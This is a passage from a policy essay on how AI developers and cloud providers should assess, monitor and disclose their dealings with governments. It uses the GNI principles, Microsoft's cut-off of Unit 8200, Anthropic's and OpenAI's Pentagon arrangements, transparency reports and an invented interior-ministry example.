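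The developer also has to choose where to apply the restriction. If it adds a filter for users in that country, users elsewhere can still read about the election, and the developer can remove the filter when the government changes. If it trains the model to avoid the subject, the restriction may affect users everywhere and be difficult to undo. The Global Network Initiative warns governments that conditions on a model's inputs, such as its training data, are likely to have disproportionate effects, while limits on outputs can be narrower. By the same reasoning, developers that must comply should filter by country rather than change the model.

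A filter also lets the developer tell users that it has blocked an answer and which ministry ordered it to, as the Guidelines require for blocked content. If the developer instead trains the model to give bland answers, users see no such notice and may conclude that there was little to say about the election.

The procedure is least reliable against informal pressure. The Global Network Initiative's Guidelines bar members from voluntary agreements that limit users' expression or privacy in ways that conflict with the Principles, a firmer rule than most in the Guidelines. A member therefore could not promise the ministry that its model would stay silent about the election in exchange for a contract. But the developer might make the same change without an agreement, because it read about an attorney general's threat in the newspaper. Developers also adjust their models' political answers for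 their own reasons, some of them legitimate, such as accuracy. Unless staff record why they made each change, outsiders and even the developer's own board may be unable to tell which ones were a response to the threat.

### Giving officials early access

Governments increasingly ask to examine models before public release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to give the UK's AI Safety Institute this access for testing, according to the GNI's brief. In June 2026 OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to the US government and then, at the government's request, released them only to a small group of trusted partners, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described this as one of two cases that summer in which fears about cyberattacks led officials to improvise regulation. The other concerned Anthropic's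 models. The heads of all three developers support outside testing before release.

A procedure for resisting the state doesn't suit government requests to test a model before release. There may be no public users to protect yet, and the tests could prevent serious harm. A purely voluntary request also has no legal order behind it, so a reviewer who applied the legality test literally would reject it even if everyone involved thought it sensible. If a developer interpreted every testing request as narrowly as the email company interpreted the police order, the testers might be unable to find a dangerous capability.

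Technology companies' procedures for documenting government demands fit AI better than their procedures for resisting them. The developer should still ask who wants access, under what authority and for what purpose, and keep a record. One government may contain both a safety institute that wants to know whether a model can help design a pathogen and an intelligence agency that wants to try it on foreign networks. The written terms should therefore specify who may use the model, whether they may use it for anything except testing, and when access ends. If officials want a copy of the weights, the terms should also cover security and deletion.

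The necessity test does fit the part of the request that would delay a release, because a delay affects the people who would have used the model. A two-week delay while testers examine one capability is easier to justify than an open-ended restriction to companies the government trusts. The GNI also warned in *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* that officials can use the threat of regulation or the loss of benefits to coerce a developer, so a developer may not be free to refuse an arrangement that is called voluntary.

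The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, in its short version for companies, recommends that AI safety staff help assess government demands. This is especially good advice when governments want early access to a model, because a lawyer may not know whether testers need the unrestricted model or could use the ordinary version. But safety staff may be too willing to trust officials who share their worries. A developer that has let the British and US governments test its models will also have to answer the next government that asks, and lawyers and safety staff both need to look at that government's record to answer well.

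### Lifting a restriction for an agency

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on its model. Anthropic said it supported all lawful national security uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The first of the GNI's steps still make sense for such a request. The developer can ask for it in writing, find out which official has the authority to make it, and keep a record.

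After that the procedure stops working, because it is meant to protect users from the state, and here the state is the user. If the Pentagon makes a request, the user to be notified is the Pentagon itself. The officers operating the model could use a complaints channel for users, but the people they watch could not. Protecting the customer's privacy could also help conceal abuse, since an agency may cite confidentiality to stop its supplier from checking how the model is used. The procedure may not protect anyone in this case, because an officer on a closed military network doesn't meet the Global Network Initiative's definition of a user.

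The developer can usually refuse, as with any sale, but deciding whether to refuse is difficult. A procedure designed for demands that companies must obey gives little help with that decision.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI)'s *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) summarises a members' call about companies whose customers are governments. It recognises that these companies may not be able to see what a government does with a service, and stresses due diligence on the customer's human rights record. Civil society experts on the call recommended contract terms that let a company leave if the government violates the contract or international law. The GNI still directs companies to the UN Guiding Principles for their overall approach, and offers its own Principles as guidance on privacy and expression.

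IHRB urged Anthropic in March 2026 to join the GNI. Membership could bring outside assessment and advice from companies that have dealt with governments for longer. The GNI's procedure would help whenever police wanted a user's conversations, but it would have done much less to settle the Pentagon's request. Olivier Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, argues that governments and developers now decide questions such as the use of AI for mass surveillance by contract, and that the affected populations have no formal way to contest the terms. The GNI's procedure does not give them one either, and foreigners cannot contest the terms through elections because they have no vote.

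### What the GNI would have to rewrite

The GNI could keep most of its procedure, with changes to the individual steps, if it changed whom it protects. It would consider everyone on whom the customer uses the model, and the rights it protects would include life, liberty and freedom from discrimination.

| Present rule for a demand | Possible rule for a state customer |
|---|---|
| Ask for the legal basis of the demand. | Ask for the legal basis of the intended use, and who reviews it. |
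| Test the effect on users' expression and privacy. | Test the effect on every right of the people the agency will act upon. |
| Interpret the demand narrowly. | Limit any exemption to a named unit, purpose and period. |
| Seek changes or challenge the demand in court. | Offer a narrower exemption, and refuse if the agency rejects it. |
| Record demands for data and restrictions on content. | Also record requests to loosen a usage policy, including those the developer refused. |
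| Let users complain. | Let anyone complain who thinks the agency's use has harmed them. |

In the example of the invented interior ministry, the contract requires an officer to listen to a recording before detaining anyone based on the model's summary. The ministry now asks the developer to drop this rule for its counter-terrorism unit, which expects to make 40 arrests a month and says it must act fast.

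The developer asks which law lets the unit detain people on an unchecked summary, and the ministry cites its general power of arrest. That may be enough for legality, and preventing attacks is clearly a legitimate aim. But the exemption fails on necessity. If each recording lasts ten minutes, listening to all 40 would take less than seven hours a month, so the exemption would save very little time while removing the main protection against a mistaken arrest. The developer could offer a smaller change, under which an officer facing an immediate threat hears only the passage the summary relies on. This reasoning did not depend on who the developer's user was, which suggests that the test needs little rewriting.

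The answer depends on the ministry telling the truth. It could exaggerate the urgency or invent the number of arrests, and much of the evidence may be secret. The email company had a similar problem with the police chief, but it held the disputed data and could see how much he was asking for, whereas the developer may see neither the calls nor the arrests.

Notifying the people affected is harder still, because the developer won't normally know the names of those detained, and telling a suspect during an investigation could ruin it. The nearest equivalent to OpenAI's delayed notice would be a contract term requiring the ministry to tell detained people, once secrecy is no longer justified, that it relied on a machine summary. Their lawyers could then ask for the recording. A ministry that jails its critics would probably refuse the term or ignore it, but if it refused, the developer would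 at least find out before signing the contract.

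## How is misuse noticed after the sale, and who decides what to do?

A contract that limits how a ministry may use a model protects people only if the developer finds out when the ministry breaks it. The ministry has little reason to report itself, and the people affected may not know the model exists. In Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military, the best-documented case so far, journalists found the problem before the company did.

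### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sold Israel's defence ministry software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. The military's use of its products rose sharply after the Hamas attack of October 2023, according to a February 2025 investigation described in AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. After employees complained, Microsoft ran an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts.

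In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that a review, based on interviews with dozens of employees and on internal documents, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms. Microsoft also said it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

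The terms gave the reviewers little guidance. Read literally, they banned any use that inflicts harm on individuals. Armies inflict such harm as part of their lawful work, so a reviewer applying that rule would struggle to tell a breach from ordinary military activity.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian published an investigation with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the Israeli army's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure. This let the unit store the calls of millions of people, when its own servers could hold those of only tens of thousands of suspects.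 Several sources described a goal of "a million calls an hour".

The documents suggested that servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank but lacked a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the archive. Other sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

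Microsoft told the reporters its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians through its services. The Israeli military said it dealt with companies under legally supervised agreements and acted within international law to counter terrorism. After publication, the military sent a second statement denying that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data.

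On 15 August Microsoft opened a new review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, but its cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

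The military's second statement is hard to reconcile with this finding. But Microsoft confirmed less than some accounts suggest. It has never said the stored files were intercepted calls, because nobody working for the company looked at them.

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office left. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that headquarters had sent a team to examine whether the office had been open about the ministry's use of Microsoft systems, and that the inquiry had extended to other military units. Several managers responsible for governance also left. Microsoft declined to comment on the report. *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, from Ynet, another Israeli outlet, reports that headquarters feared other bodies were secretly breaking the terms with the local branch's knowledge.

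Microsoft closed the case on 4 June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It reported the same factual findings as in September and announced five changes to its procedures. It did not repeat its May 2025 claim that it had found no evidence of harm to people in Gaza.

### Why journalists found it first

Microsoft and Covington worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, and did not open the ministry's files. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments.

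Those commitments have a good purpose, because a provider that reads an army's files whenever a newspaper makes an allegation could do the same to a hospital or a human rights group. But the commitments do not fully explain why the first review found nothing. Microsoft presumably had most of the same business records in May as in September. The main change was that The Guardian had given it what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations", so the second team knew what to look for.

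A supplier could look for such patterns without waiting for a newspaper to report them. Suppose an analyst at a cloud company sees that an intelligence unit has bought thousands of terabytes of storage abroad, that the total grows every month, and that the unit is also paying for speech transcription and translation. This would not prove mass surveillance, since the files could be drone footage or ordinary backups, but it would justify asking the customer for an explanation. Microsoft eventually gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. A supplier could write into the contract that a customer must explain unusual patterns of use or lose the service.

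Some of Microsoft's employees may already have known about the misuse. The leaked documents describe daily contact between its engineers and Unit 8200. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives of the Israeli subsidiary heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. The source said "you don't have to be a genius" to guess the rest. According to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*, the company's internal investigation found that several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists there. People familiar with the investigation said it had examined conflicting loyalties after the October 2023 attack.

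These accounts rest mostly on anonymous sources, and Microsoft denies that its leaders supported a surveillance project. If the accounts are right, Microsoft's failure differed from Yahoo's in China. Yahoo's headquarters had no procedure for reviewing the police request. Microsoft had policies and reviewers, but the people closest to the customer did not pass on what they knew. Some of them may not have been free to, since an employee with a security clearance from a foreign government may be legally barred from telling head office what he has seen.

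The Israeli government seems to have noticed the human rights problem early. In a 2022 legal opinion reported by +972 Magazine, the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws required companies to check their supply chains for abuses and that courts might order them to restrict services to Israel, but Unit 8200 went ahead.

### What the cut-off achieved

Fifty days passed between The Guardian's report and Microsoft's decision. The Guardian later reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes of data, out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, and that it planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered the newspaper's questions, according to GeekWire.

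Israeli accounts disagree about how much damage the decision did. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that it was not harming the army's operations. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion piece from the Israel Democracy Institute, argued that it had already affected signals intelligence and that the battlefield could be next. Both sides had a reason to slant their accounts, officials to play down the damage and the opinion writer to stress it.

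By May 2026, defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes. The newspaper added that both companies are believed to have signed terms that make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally. Microsoft ended its own part in the storage, but the surveillance may well have continued with a provider that has less freedom to object. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid, which wanted Microsoft to stop serving the Israeli military altogether, called Microsoft's decision unprecedented but insufficient.

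Microsoft could have acted faster, though doing so had drawbacks. A public review gives the customer time to move its data. Blocking the transfer would have meant keeping a state from its own intelligence files on the basis of a newspaper report, which few governments would forgive. Microsoft could have taken the smaller step of pausing transcription and translation for the unit while the lawyers worked. That would have left the files untouched but made a large audio archive much harder to search.

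### Who should decide

In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) asks whether a company should make such decisions at all. He argues that courts tend to defer to governments on national security and that internal watchdogs are unreliable after a shock like the October 2023 attack, so a supplier may be the only effective outside check. But he doubts that technology companies are well placed to judge surveillance programmes. He asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the programme itself, should also worry about the unit's use of Word and Excel. He also warns that governments may stop relying on foreign suppliers that can cut them off without notice, and he wants companies to publish clear policies.

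His concerns are a good reason to settle beforehand who decides and on what grounds. A state customer can then read the rules and plan for them, which it cannot do when a company president is responding to a newspaper report and to protesters in his office.

In its annex on AI, the Global Network Initiative recommends that a human rights team led by a senior manager oversee and approve the measures a company takes against risks. It also recommends that management report regularly to the board, and that staff receive training that matches the risks they handle. Together with the OECD's advice to pause flagged sales and Ruggie's advice to reassess when conditions change, this gives a fairly complete process. Staff notice a problem and have a safe way to report it. A human rights team with the authority to stop a contract investigates, and senior executives make the largest decisions under the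 board's supervision.

Microsoft had parts of this chain before August 2025, and its five changes strengthen several of them.

| Part of the chain | What Microsoft already had | What it added or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Review before signing national security contracts | A review process | Changes to make the process more effective, already under way in June 2026 |
| Oversight of staff with foreign security clearances | A policy of following local clearance laws | A review of how it manages clearances in certain countries, and clearer guidance |
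| Fresh review when conditions change | A general commitment to update its assessments | Periodic policy reviews and a new look at what should trigger extra due diligence |
| Guidance on when to escalate | Training on company policies | More guidance on acceptable use and on escalating questions |
| Protected reporting by staff | A portal for legal, ethical and workplace concerns | "Trusted Technology Review", a section for practices that may break company policies on developing and deploying its technology |
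| Human rights staff who can stop a contract | A human rights team | The lead on triggers and escalation, but no stated power to stop a contract |
| Board oversight | A board that defended the programme to shareholders | No change announced |

The gap in the second-to-last row matters most. +972 Magazine reports that Microsoft's internal documents in 2023 forecast hundreds of millions of dollars over five years from its partnership with Unit 8200. A human rights team that could only advise would have had to argue against contracts expected to bring in that much money, but if it could put a contract on hold, the sales team would have to make the case for going ahead.

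The second weakness is in what triggers a review. Microsoft had already said that it updated assessments when conditions changed, and a war in which a customer's use of its products soars is plainly such a change. Yet by its own account, the company carried out its reviews in response to reports and complaints in 2025, more than a year after the war began. Under a general promise to reassess, someone still has to decide when a review is due. A review could instead start automatically after a fixed trigger, such as the outbreak of war, a coup, an emergency law, use by a new military unit or a doubling in volume.

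Microsoft opened the channel for staff in November 2025 and told investors about it that month in *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025). Employees can report anonymously, and the company's rule against retaliation applies. But in late August, Microsoft had fired four employees who took part in protests on its premises, including two who joined a sit-in at Smith's office. It cited serious breaches of policy and safety concerns. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) argues that the firings appear retaliatory and may deter others from reporting harm.

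A company can reasonably dismiss people who occupy an executive's office, but colleagues who saw the dismissals may think the employees were punished for their concerns as well as for the sit-in. The investors also say employees had been raising the same risks since 2024. Microsoft could make the new channel more credible by having it report to the board, including figures on how many concerns led to a change.

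The investors have also criticised the five steps for lacking deadlines. They want a report on how well Microsoft's due diligence detects misuse by customers. The board called an earlier version of the request unnecessary because outsiders had already evaluated the company's processes, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). That version won just over 26 percent of the vote in December 2025, and shareholders vote on the new one on 8 December 2026. EFF, Amnesty International and other groups went further in a joint letter in May 2026, asking Microsoft to suspend business tied to serious abuses.

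### An escalation at the interior ministry

The invented interior ministry shows how such a chain might work for a developer. Its contract covers only calls under a court warrant, which would come to about 475,000 a year, or 9,100 a week. In the twentieth week the ministry sends 15,000 calls, although the court has issued no new warrants.

The jump triggers an automatic alert, which the engineer on duty has to send to the head of human rights, not to the account manager, the same day. The ministry could have an innocent explanation, such as a kidnapping that made the suspects' phones unusually busy. The head of human rights therefore caps the service at its normal volume, gives the ministry three days to explain and asks the independent auditor to check 200 of the warrant numbers. Capping the service is a much easier decision than cutting it off completely because existing investigations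 can continue.

Suppose the auditor finds that 30 of the 200 calls came from phones that no warrant covers. If the sample is typical, the ministry submitted more than 2,000 such calls that week. The head of human rights then suspends the service and tells the chief executive and the board. The sales team can give its view but has no vote.

Restarting the service should require more authority than stopping it, because a mistaken suspension leaves the ministry without the service for a few days, while a mistaken decision to continue could put somebody in prison. For example, one senior person might be able to suspend the service, but only the chief executive could restore it, with written reasons that go to the board. A manager who dislikes the customer's politics could abuse this rule, so the board should also review suspensions that turn out to be unfounded.

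### What an AI developer can see

A recording in cloud storage looks much like any other file unless somebody opens it. But when a developer hosts its own model, every question and answer passes through its systems. Automated checks can screen them, and the model can refuse a request immediately. If an officer asks for a list of callers who criticised the president, the developer may learn about it within seconds.

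This advantage depends on the contract as much as on the technology. Microsoft also supplied the Israeli ministry with AI services, and its investigators did not look at the content of those services either. A developer that promises a state customer the same privacy will know little more than a cloud provider. It could instead agree in advance that software screens every request, that a few named employees may read the ones it flags, and that they delete the rest after a fixed period.

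Screening also misses abuse that is visible only across many requests. The instruction "Translate this call" is the same whether the caller is a trafficker or a teacher. To detect such abuse, the developer would have to combine the content with the volumes and the warrant numbers, as it did in the example.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose the ministry makes a million requests a year, of which 1,000 are abusive, and the screening catches 80 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the legitimate ones. Reviewers would receive about 10,800 alerts a year, or 30 a day, and only 800 would involve abuse. A small team could handle that for one ministry but not for a hundred, and tired reviewers would start to dismiss alerts without reading them.

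### When the model runs on the customer's systems

Developers lose most of their ability to notice misuse when a model runs on a classified network. In April 2026 Anthropic told a US appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, it could not see how they were used and had no technical means of controlling them or shutting them down, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday described the filing as an attempt to rebut the government's claim that the company was a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that it could not interfere. But without visibility, it also could not have detected a breach of its own limits. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the department's uses of its model, all areas where a breach could be grave.

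OpenAI says it kept more control in its own agreement with the department. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War*, its models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety systems, and OpenAI employees with security clearances stay "in the loop". The company argues that this makes its limits easier to enforce than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see how its models are used and has employees who understand what they see, both of which Microsoft lacked.

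Microsoft's difficulties with clearances suggest that a report of misuse could stall inside the developer, because a cleared engineer who notices a forbidden use may not be allowed to describe it to an uncleared manager. The developer would need a cleared person at every level that decides how to respond, including at least one on the human rights team and one on the board. It would also have to agree with the government beforehand on how to raise a concern without revealing an operation.

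Where the customer controls everything, the developer has to rely on others to notice misuse. The contract could require the agency to keep logs it can't alter and to let an inspector with a security clearance compare them with the permitted uses. The inspector would normally work for the same government, so the value of this check depends on how independent the inspector is. The developer gets another chance to act when the agency wants a newer model, which may be within months at the present pace of progress. The developer could agree to supply each new version only after a satisfactory inspection of the previous version's logs.

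## What can a developer disclose about its dealings with states?

The public learned about Unit 8200's use of Azure from journalists, and Microsoft confirmed parts of their report seven weeks later. A developer could disclose more about its state customers without waiting for a leak, although some details are secret, sometimes for good reason.

### What Principle 21 requires

Under Principle 21, a company should be ready to explain publicly how it deals with harm to people's rights, especially when those people or their representatives raise concerns. If its work carries a risk of severe harm, it should also publish formal reports. Ruggie wanted companies to give readers enough information to judge whether the response to a particular harm was adequate (full text in "The World and Japan" Database, 2011). A developer selling to an interior ministry that might jail its critics would therefore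 have to explain what it did about that danger, not just publish a web page about its commitment to human rights.

Ruggie accepted that publication should not endanger the people affected or the company's staff, or breach "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality". The developer could keep its prices secret, and it should not name a local lawyer who told it about wrongful arrests. But a ministry that wants to hide a contract because voters would dislike it has no legitimate commercial reason for secrecy. Ruggie does not list national security as a reason for withholding information, though under Principle 23 companies should obey the law, including laws on official secrets.

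### Transparency reports since 2010

The technology industry's main form of disclosure is the transparency report. Google (2010) published the first, which it called a "Government Requests tool" and which covered July to December 2009. It gave the number of requests for user data and for content removal in each jurisdiction, and the number of removal requests Google had not complied with. Google did not yet publish comparable figures for user data requests.

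Ross's *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice about government restrictions* (2026) describes transparency reports as standard practice in the industry, though half of the 14 companies in Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2025 RDR Index* (2025) published no count of government demands for user data. The reports are also hard to compare because companies count different requests. Officials sometimes ask a platform to remove a post under the platform's own rules instead of citing a law. Most companies leave these requests out of their totals, but Google's *Transparency Report* includes them. Campaigners also want companies to name the agency behind each request, so that readers can see whether it came from a court or a local police chief.

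Even imperfect totals have been useful. Bolo Bhi, a Pakistani digital rights group, cites them in lawsuits against officials who misuse their authority over technology companies. Companies also have to keep proper records to produce the totals. According to Ross, one company changed how it collects and keeps user data partly because government demands were growing broader.

A journalist who reads that her government made 900 requests doesn't know whether any of them concerned her. If the company notifies her, she can find a lawyer and contest the request. The Wikimedia Foundation promises its users at least ten days' notice when it can, but that leaves little time to find a lawyer. A company can't notify users when officials have direct access to its systems, because it never sees a request.

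American courts can also forbid a company to tell a user about a demand, and large technology companies receive thousands of these secrecy orders a year, according to Office of Senator Coons' *NDO Fairness Act*. Microsoft's *House passes historic reforms to rein in secret surveillance* describes a leak investigation in which the Justice Department obtained such orders without telling the court that some of the accounts belonged to members of Congress. Microsoft accepts that temporary secrecy is right in some cases, such as child exploitation, but wants judges to examine the facts behind each order. By the end of August 2026, the House of Representatives had passed for the third time a bill that would require this, according to Reform Government Surveillance's *RGS Applauds Third Passage of the NDO Fairness Act* (2026). Courts have already set some limits. In July 2025, a federal appeals court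 struck down an order that imposed secrecy on subpoenas the government had yet to issue, according to Inside Privacy's *Federal court invalidates prospective blanket NDO* (2025).

Companies may report how many secret national security demands they receive, but only in bands. PolicyRisk's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders* (2026) lists four permitted formats, from bands of 1,000 twice a year to bands of 100 once a year. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands, so it may have received none or as many as 249.

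Twitter tried to publish exact figures for the second half of 2013, but the FBI redacted them. The company sued and lost on appeal in 2023 (Justia, *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland, et al*, 2023). Judge Daniel Bress wrote that the figures could help foreign adversaries work out what the government was monitoring (Fortune, 2023). EFF called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". The figures were almost ten years old by then and seem unlikely to have helped an adversary, but the judges had read classified evidence that the critics had not.

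### What frontier developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted the same kind of report.

| Developer and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
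| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The fuller reports also show how often the companies handed over any data. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for seven of the 20 requests for account details.

These figures don't cover sales. The developer in the invented example could process 475,000 intercepted calls a year for the interior ministry and truthfully report that the ministry had made no demands for user data. The reports also have no category for attempts to change a model's training data or guardrails, as Ross points out. The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic to drop two of its limits would not appear in either company's tables.

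Readers can learn somewhat more from the rules companies publish. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from using its models to track people without their consent, suggest whom to arrest, or identify content for a government to censor. But Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the contract and other safeguards adequate. The policy does not disclose which agencies have such exceptions or what each may do.

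Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024) described one set of exceptions to the company's usage restrictions. Selected agencies could use its models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying sabotage campaigns, while the bans on weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in force. The disclosure was helpful because it showed readers which restrictions had changed, but it did not name the agencies or give their number.

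Anthropic's terms for US government buyers are also public, through a listing by the reseller Carahsoft, and they require buyers to follow the usage policy. A separately negotiated exception might not appear there. OpenAI has published parts of its agreement with the Pentagon.

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversing 42,000 bans on appeal. It does not say whether any belonged to a state agency, and the hub has no figures for government contracts, exceptions or refusals. Neither company's transparency page lists a human rights impact assessment of a sale to a government, whereas Microsoft did publish Foley Hoag's study of its sales to police and immigration agencies. The public sometimes hears about a refusal only because the customer complains. For example, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company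 in Trump’s America* drew on a Semafor report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance.

### A spyware company that counted its refusals

Companies almost never report how many state contracts they refuse. The clearest exception is NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the phone spyware Pegasus. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) counts 56 customers in 31 countries, divided into law enforcement, intelligence and military agencies. NSO said it had rejected about 10 percent of potential new sales over human rights concerns since 2021, opened 19 investigations into possible misuse and ended its dealings with six customers. It said its customers' confidentiality requirements prevented it from giving some further details.

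If a spyware company can publish these numbers, a developer of general-purpose models can hardly argue that customer confidentiality prevents it from publishing its own. But the numbers did not show that NSO chose its customers well. In February 2025 Amnesty International found that someone had used Pegasus to target two Serbian journalists, its third such finding in Serbia in two years, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. An Access Now lawyer complained that NSO had provided neither evidence of its enforcement nor a list of the countries it had left. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the rejected 10 percent were serious offers or enquiries that would never have led to a sale.

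NSO's January 2026 report, unlike its earlier ones, left out the numbers of customers, refusals and terminations. A developer that publishes such figures voluntarily can likewise stop when they become embarrassing. Stopping would be harder if the developer had promised in its contracts to publish the figures and its board had approved a fixed list of what to report.

### A report on state customers

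Suppose the developer in the invented example now has 60 state contracts. Its annual report might contain the following entries.

| Item | Invented entry | What a reader could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts by type of agency | 38 health, tax and benefits; 12 police and interior; 10 military and intelligence | How much of the business carries the gravest risks |
| Sensitive uses | 9 contracts for translating or summarising intercepted communications | Whether surveillance is a marginal use |
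| Exceptions to the usage policy | 3 for bomb disposal, 1 for foreign intelligence analysis; 6 requests refused | Which public limits do not apply to every customer |
| Refused sales | 5 of the 50 that reached formal review, worth 30 percent of their total value | Whether the developer turns down large contracts as well as small ones |
| Suspensions | 2, of which 1 ended the contract | Whether it enforces its terms |
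| Impact assessments | Summaries of 20, covering all 12 police and interior contracts and the 8 riskiest in health, tax and benefits | Whether its safeguards fit the danger |

The developer should count a refusal only if the sale reached formal review and failed on human rights grounds. Otherwise it could count deals that fell through over price. The value of the refused sales also matters, because five refusals worth 1 percent of the total would suggest that the developer turned down only sales it could easily afford to lose.

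Publishing small numbers can identify a customer. If the developer had only one military contract in a region, it could combine that contract with others or give a range. The range would have to be much narrower than the bands used for national security demands, since the lowest band, 0 to 249, would cover all 60 contracts.

The summaries would be the most useful part for people affected by the model. For the health ministry, the developer could report how often the model wrongly stopped claims from each language group in testing, and state that payments now continue until a caseworker decides. Claimants could then check whether their own payments continued. For the interior ministry, the developer could publish the conditions that every call needs a warrant and that an officer must listen to the recording before detaining anyone. A defence lawyer would then know to ask whether the officer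 had listened, and suspects would not learn whose phones the police were tapping.

An independent assessor should check the totals against a sample of contracts and rejected offers. Ruggie's commentary on Principle 21 recommends independent verification for human rights reports in general. Such verification would have made NSO's figures more convincing.

### What to do about classified work

Some contracts are too secret to summarize, even carefully, but a government can publish totals about secret work without exposing an operation. US intelligence agencies do so each year in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026). The law on national security demands lets a company and the government agree on a different form of publication, according to FindLaw's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (2024). A developer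 could ask for a similar agreement about its contracts.

The simplest substitute is to disclose later. Anthropic already reports national security demands after a one-year delay. A classified contract could require the developer to disclose the type of agency and any exceptions after a set period, perhaps three years from signing, unless the government gives written reasons for a further delay. This would suit an operation that has ended, but it would do little for people living under a surveillance programme that continues for a decade.

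A reviewer with a security clearance could look at the contract and the logs while the work is going on. The nearest comparison is from AI safety, where Anthropic announced in October 2026 that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would work inside the company with its hardware and internal tools. Neely (2026) reports in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that METR will publish its own risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories it sets in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

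These rules would work well for reviews of state contracts, because they would stop a developer from removing a finding merely for being embarrassing. But Anthropic shared its own secrets with METR, and a developer has no authority to share a government's. The government would have to approve the reviewer, and might classify the reviewer's objection to a redaction along with the redacted text. The contract could at least guarantee a short public statement each year on whether the reviewer saw everything they requested and whether the government kept to the terms.

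Legislators can receive details that the public cannot. Under the U.S. Code's *Semiannual report of the Attorney General*, the attorney general tells the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses of Congress how many people the government has targeted under its foreign intelligence surveillance powers. A developer could seek permission to give the same committees a list of its classified contracts, exceptions and suspensions. Unlike outside reviewers, members of Congress can question officials and cut a programme's budget, but they have less incentive to protect foreigners.

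When the customer is a foreign ministry, the obvious body to disclose to is a committee of that country's parliament, provided its members are free to criticise the security services. If they aren't, the developer could report to legislators in its own country, but few governments would buy from a company that passed their secrets to another state. The developer may then have no acceptable way to make the contract accountable, which is a reason to refuse it.

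### Objections to disclosure

The national security objection is strongest when a report would reveal which model an agency relies on and for what, because a hostile state could study that model's weaknesses or try to tamper with it. This is a reason to withhold names and technical details, which the proposed report does not include. The existence of such customers is often already public. For example, Anthropic announced in 2024 that two of its models were available to the US intelligence community.

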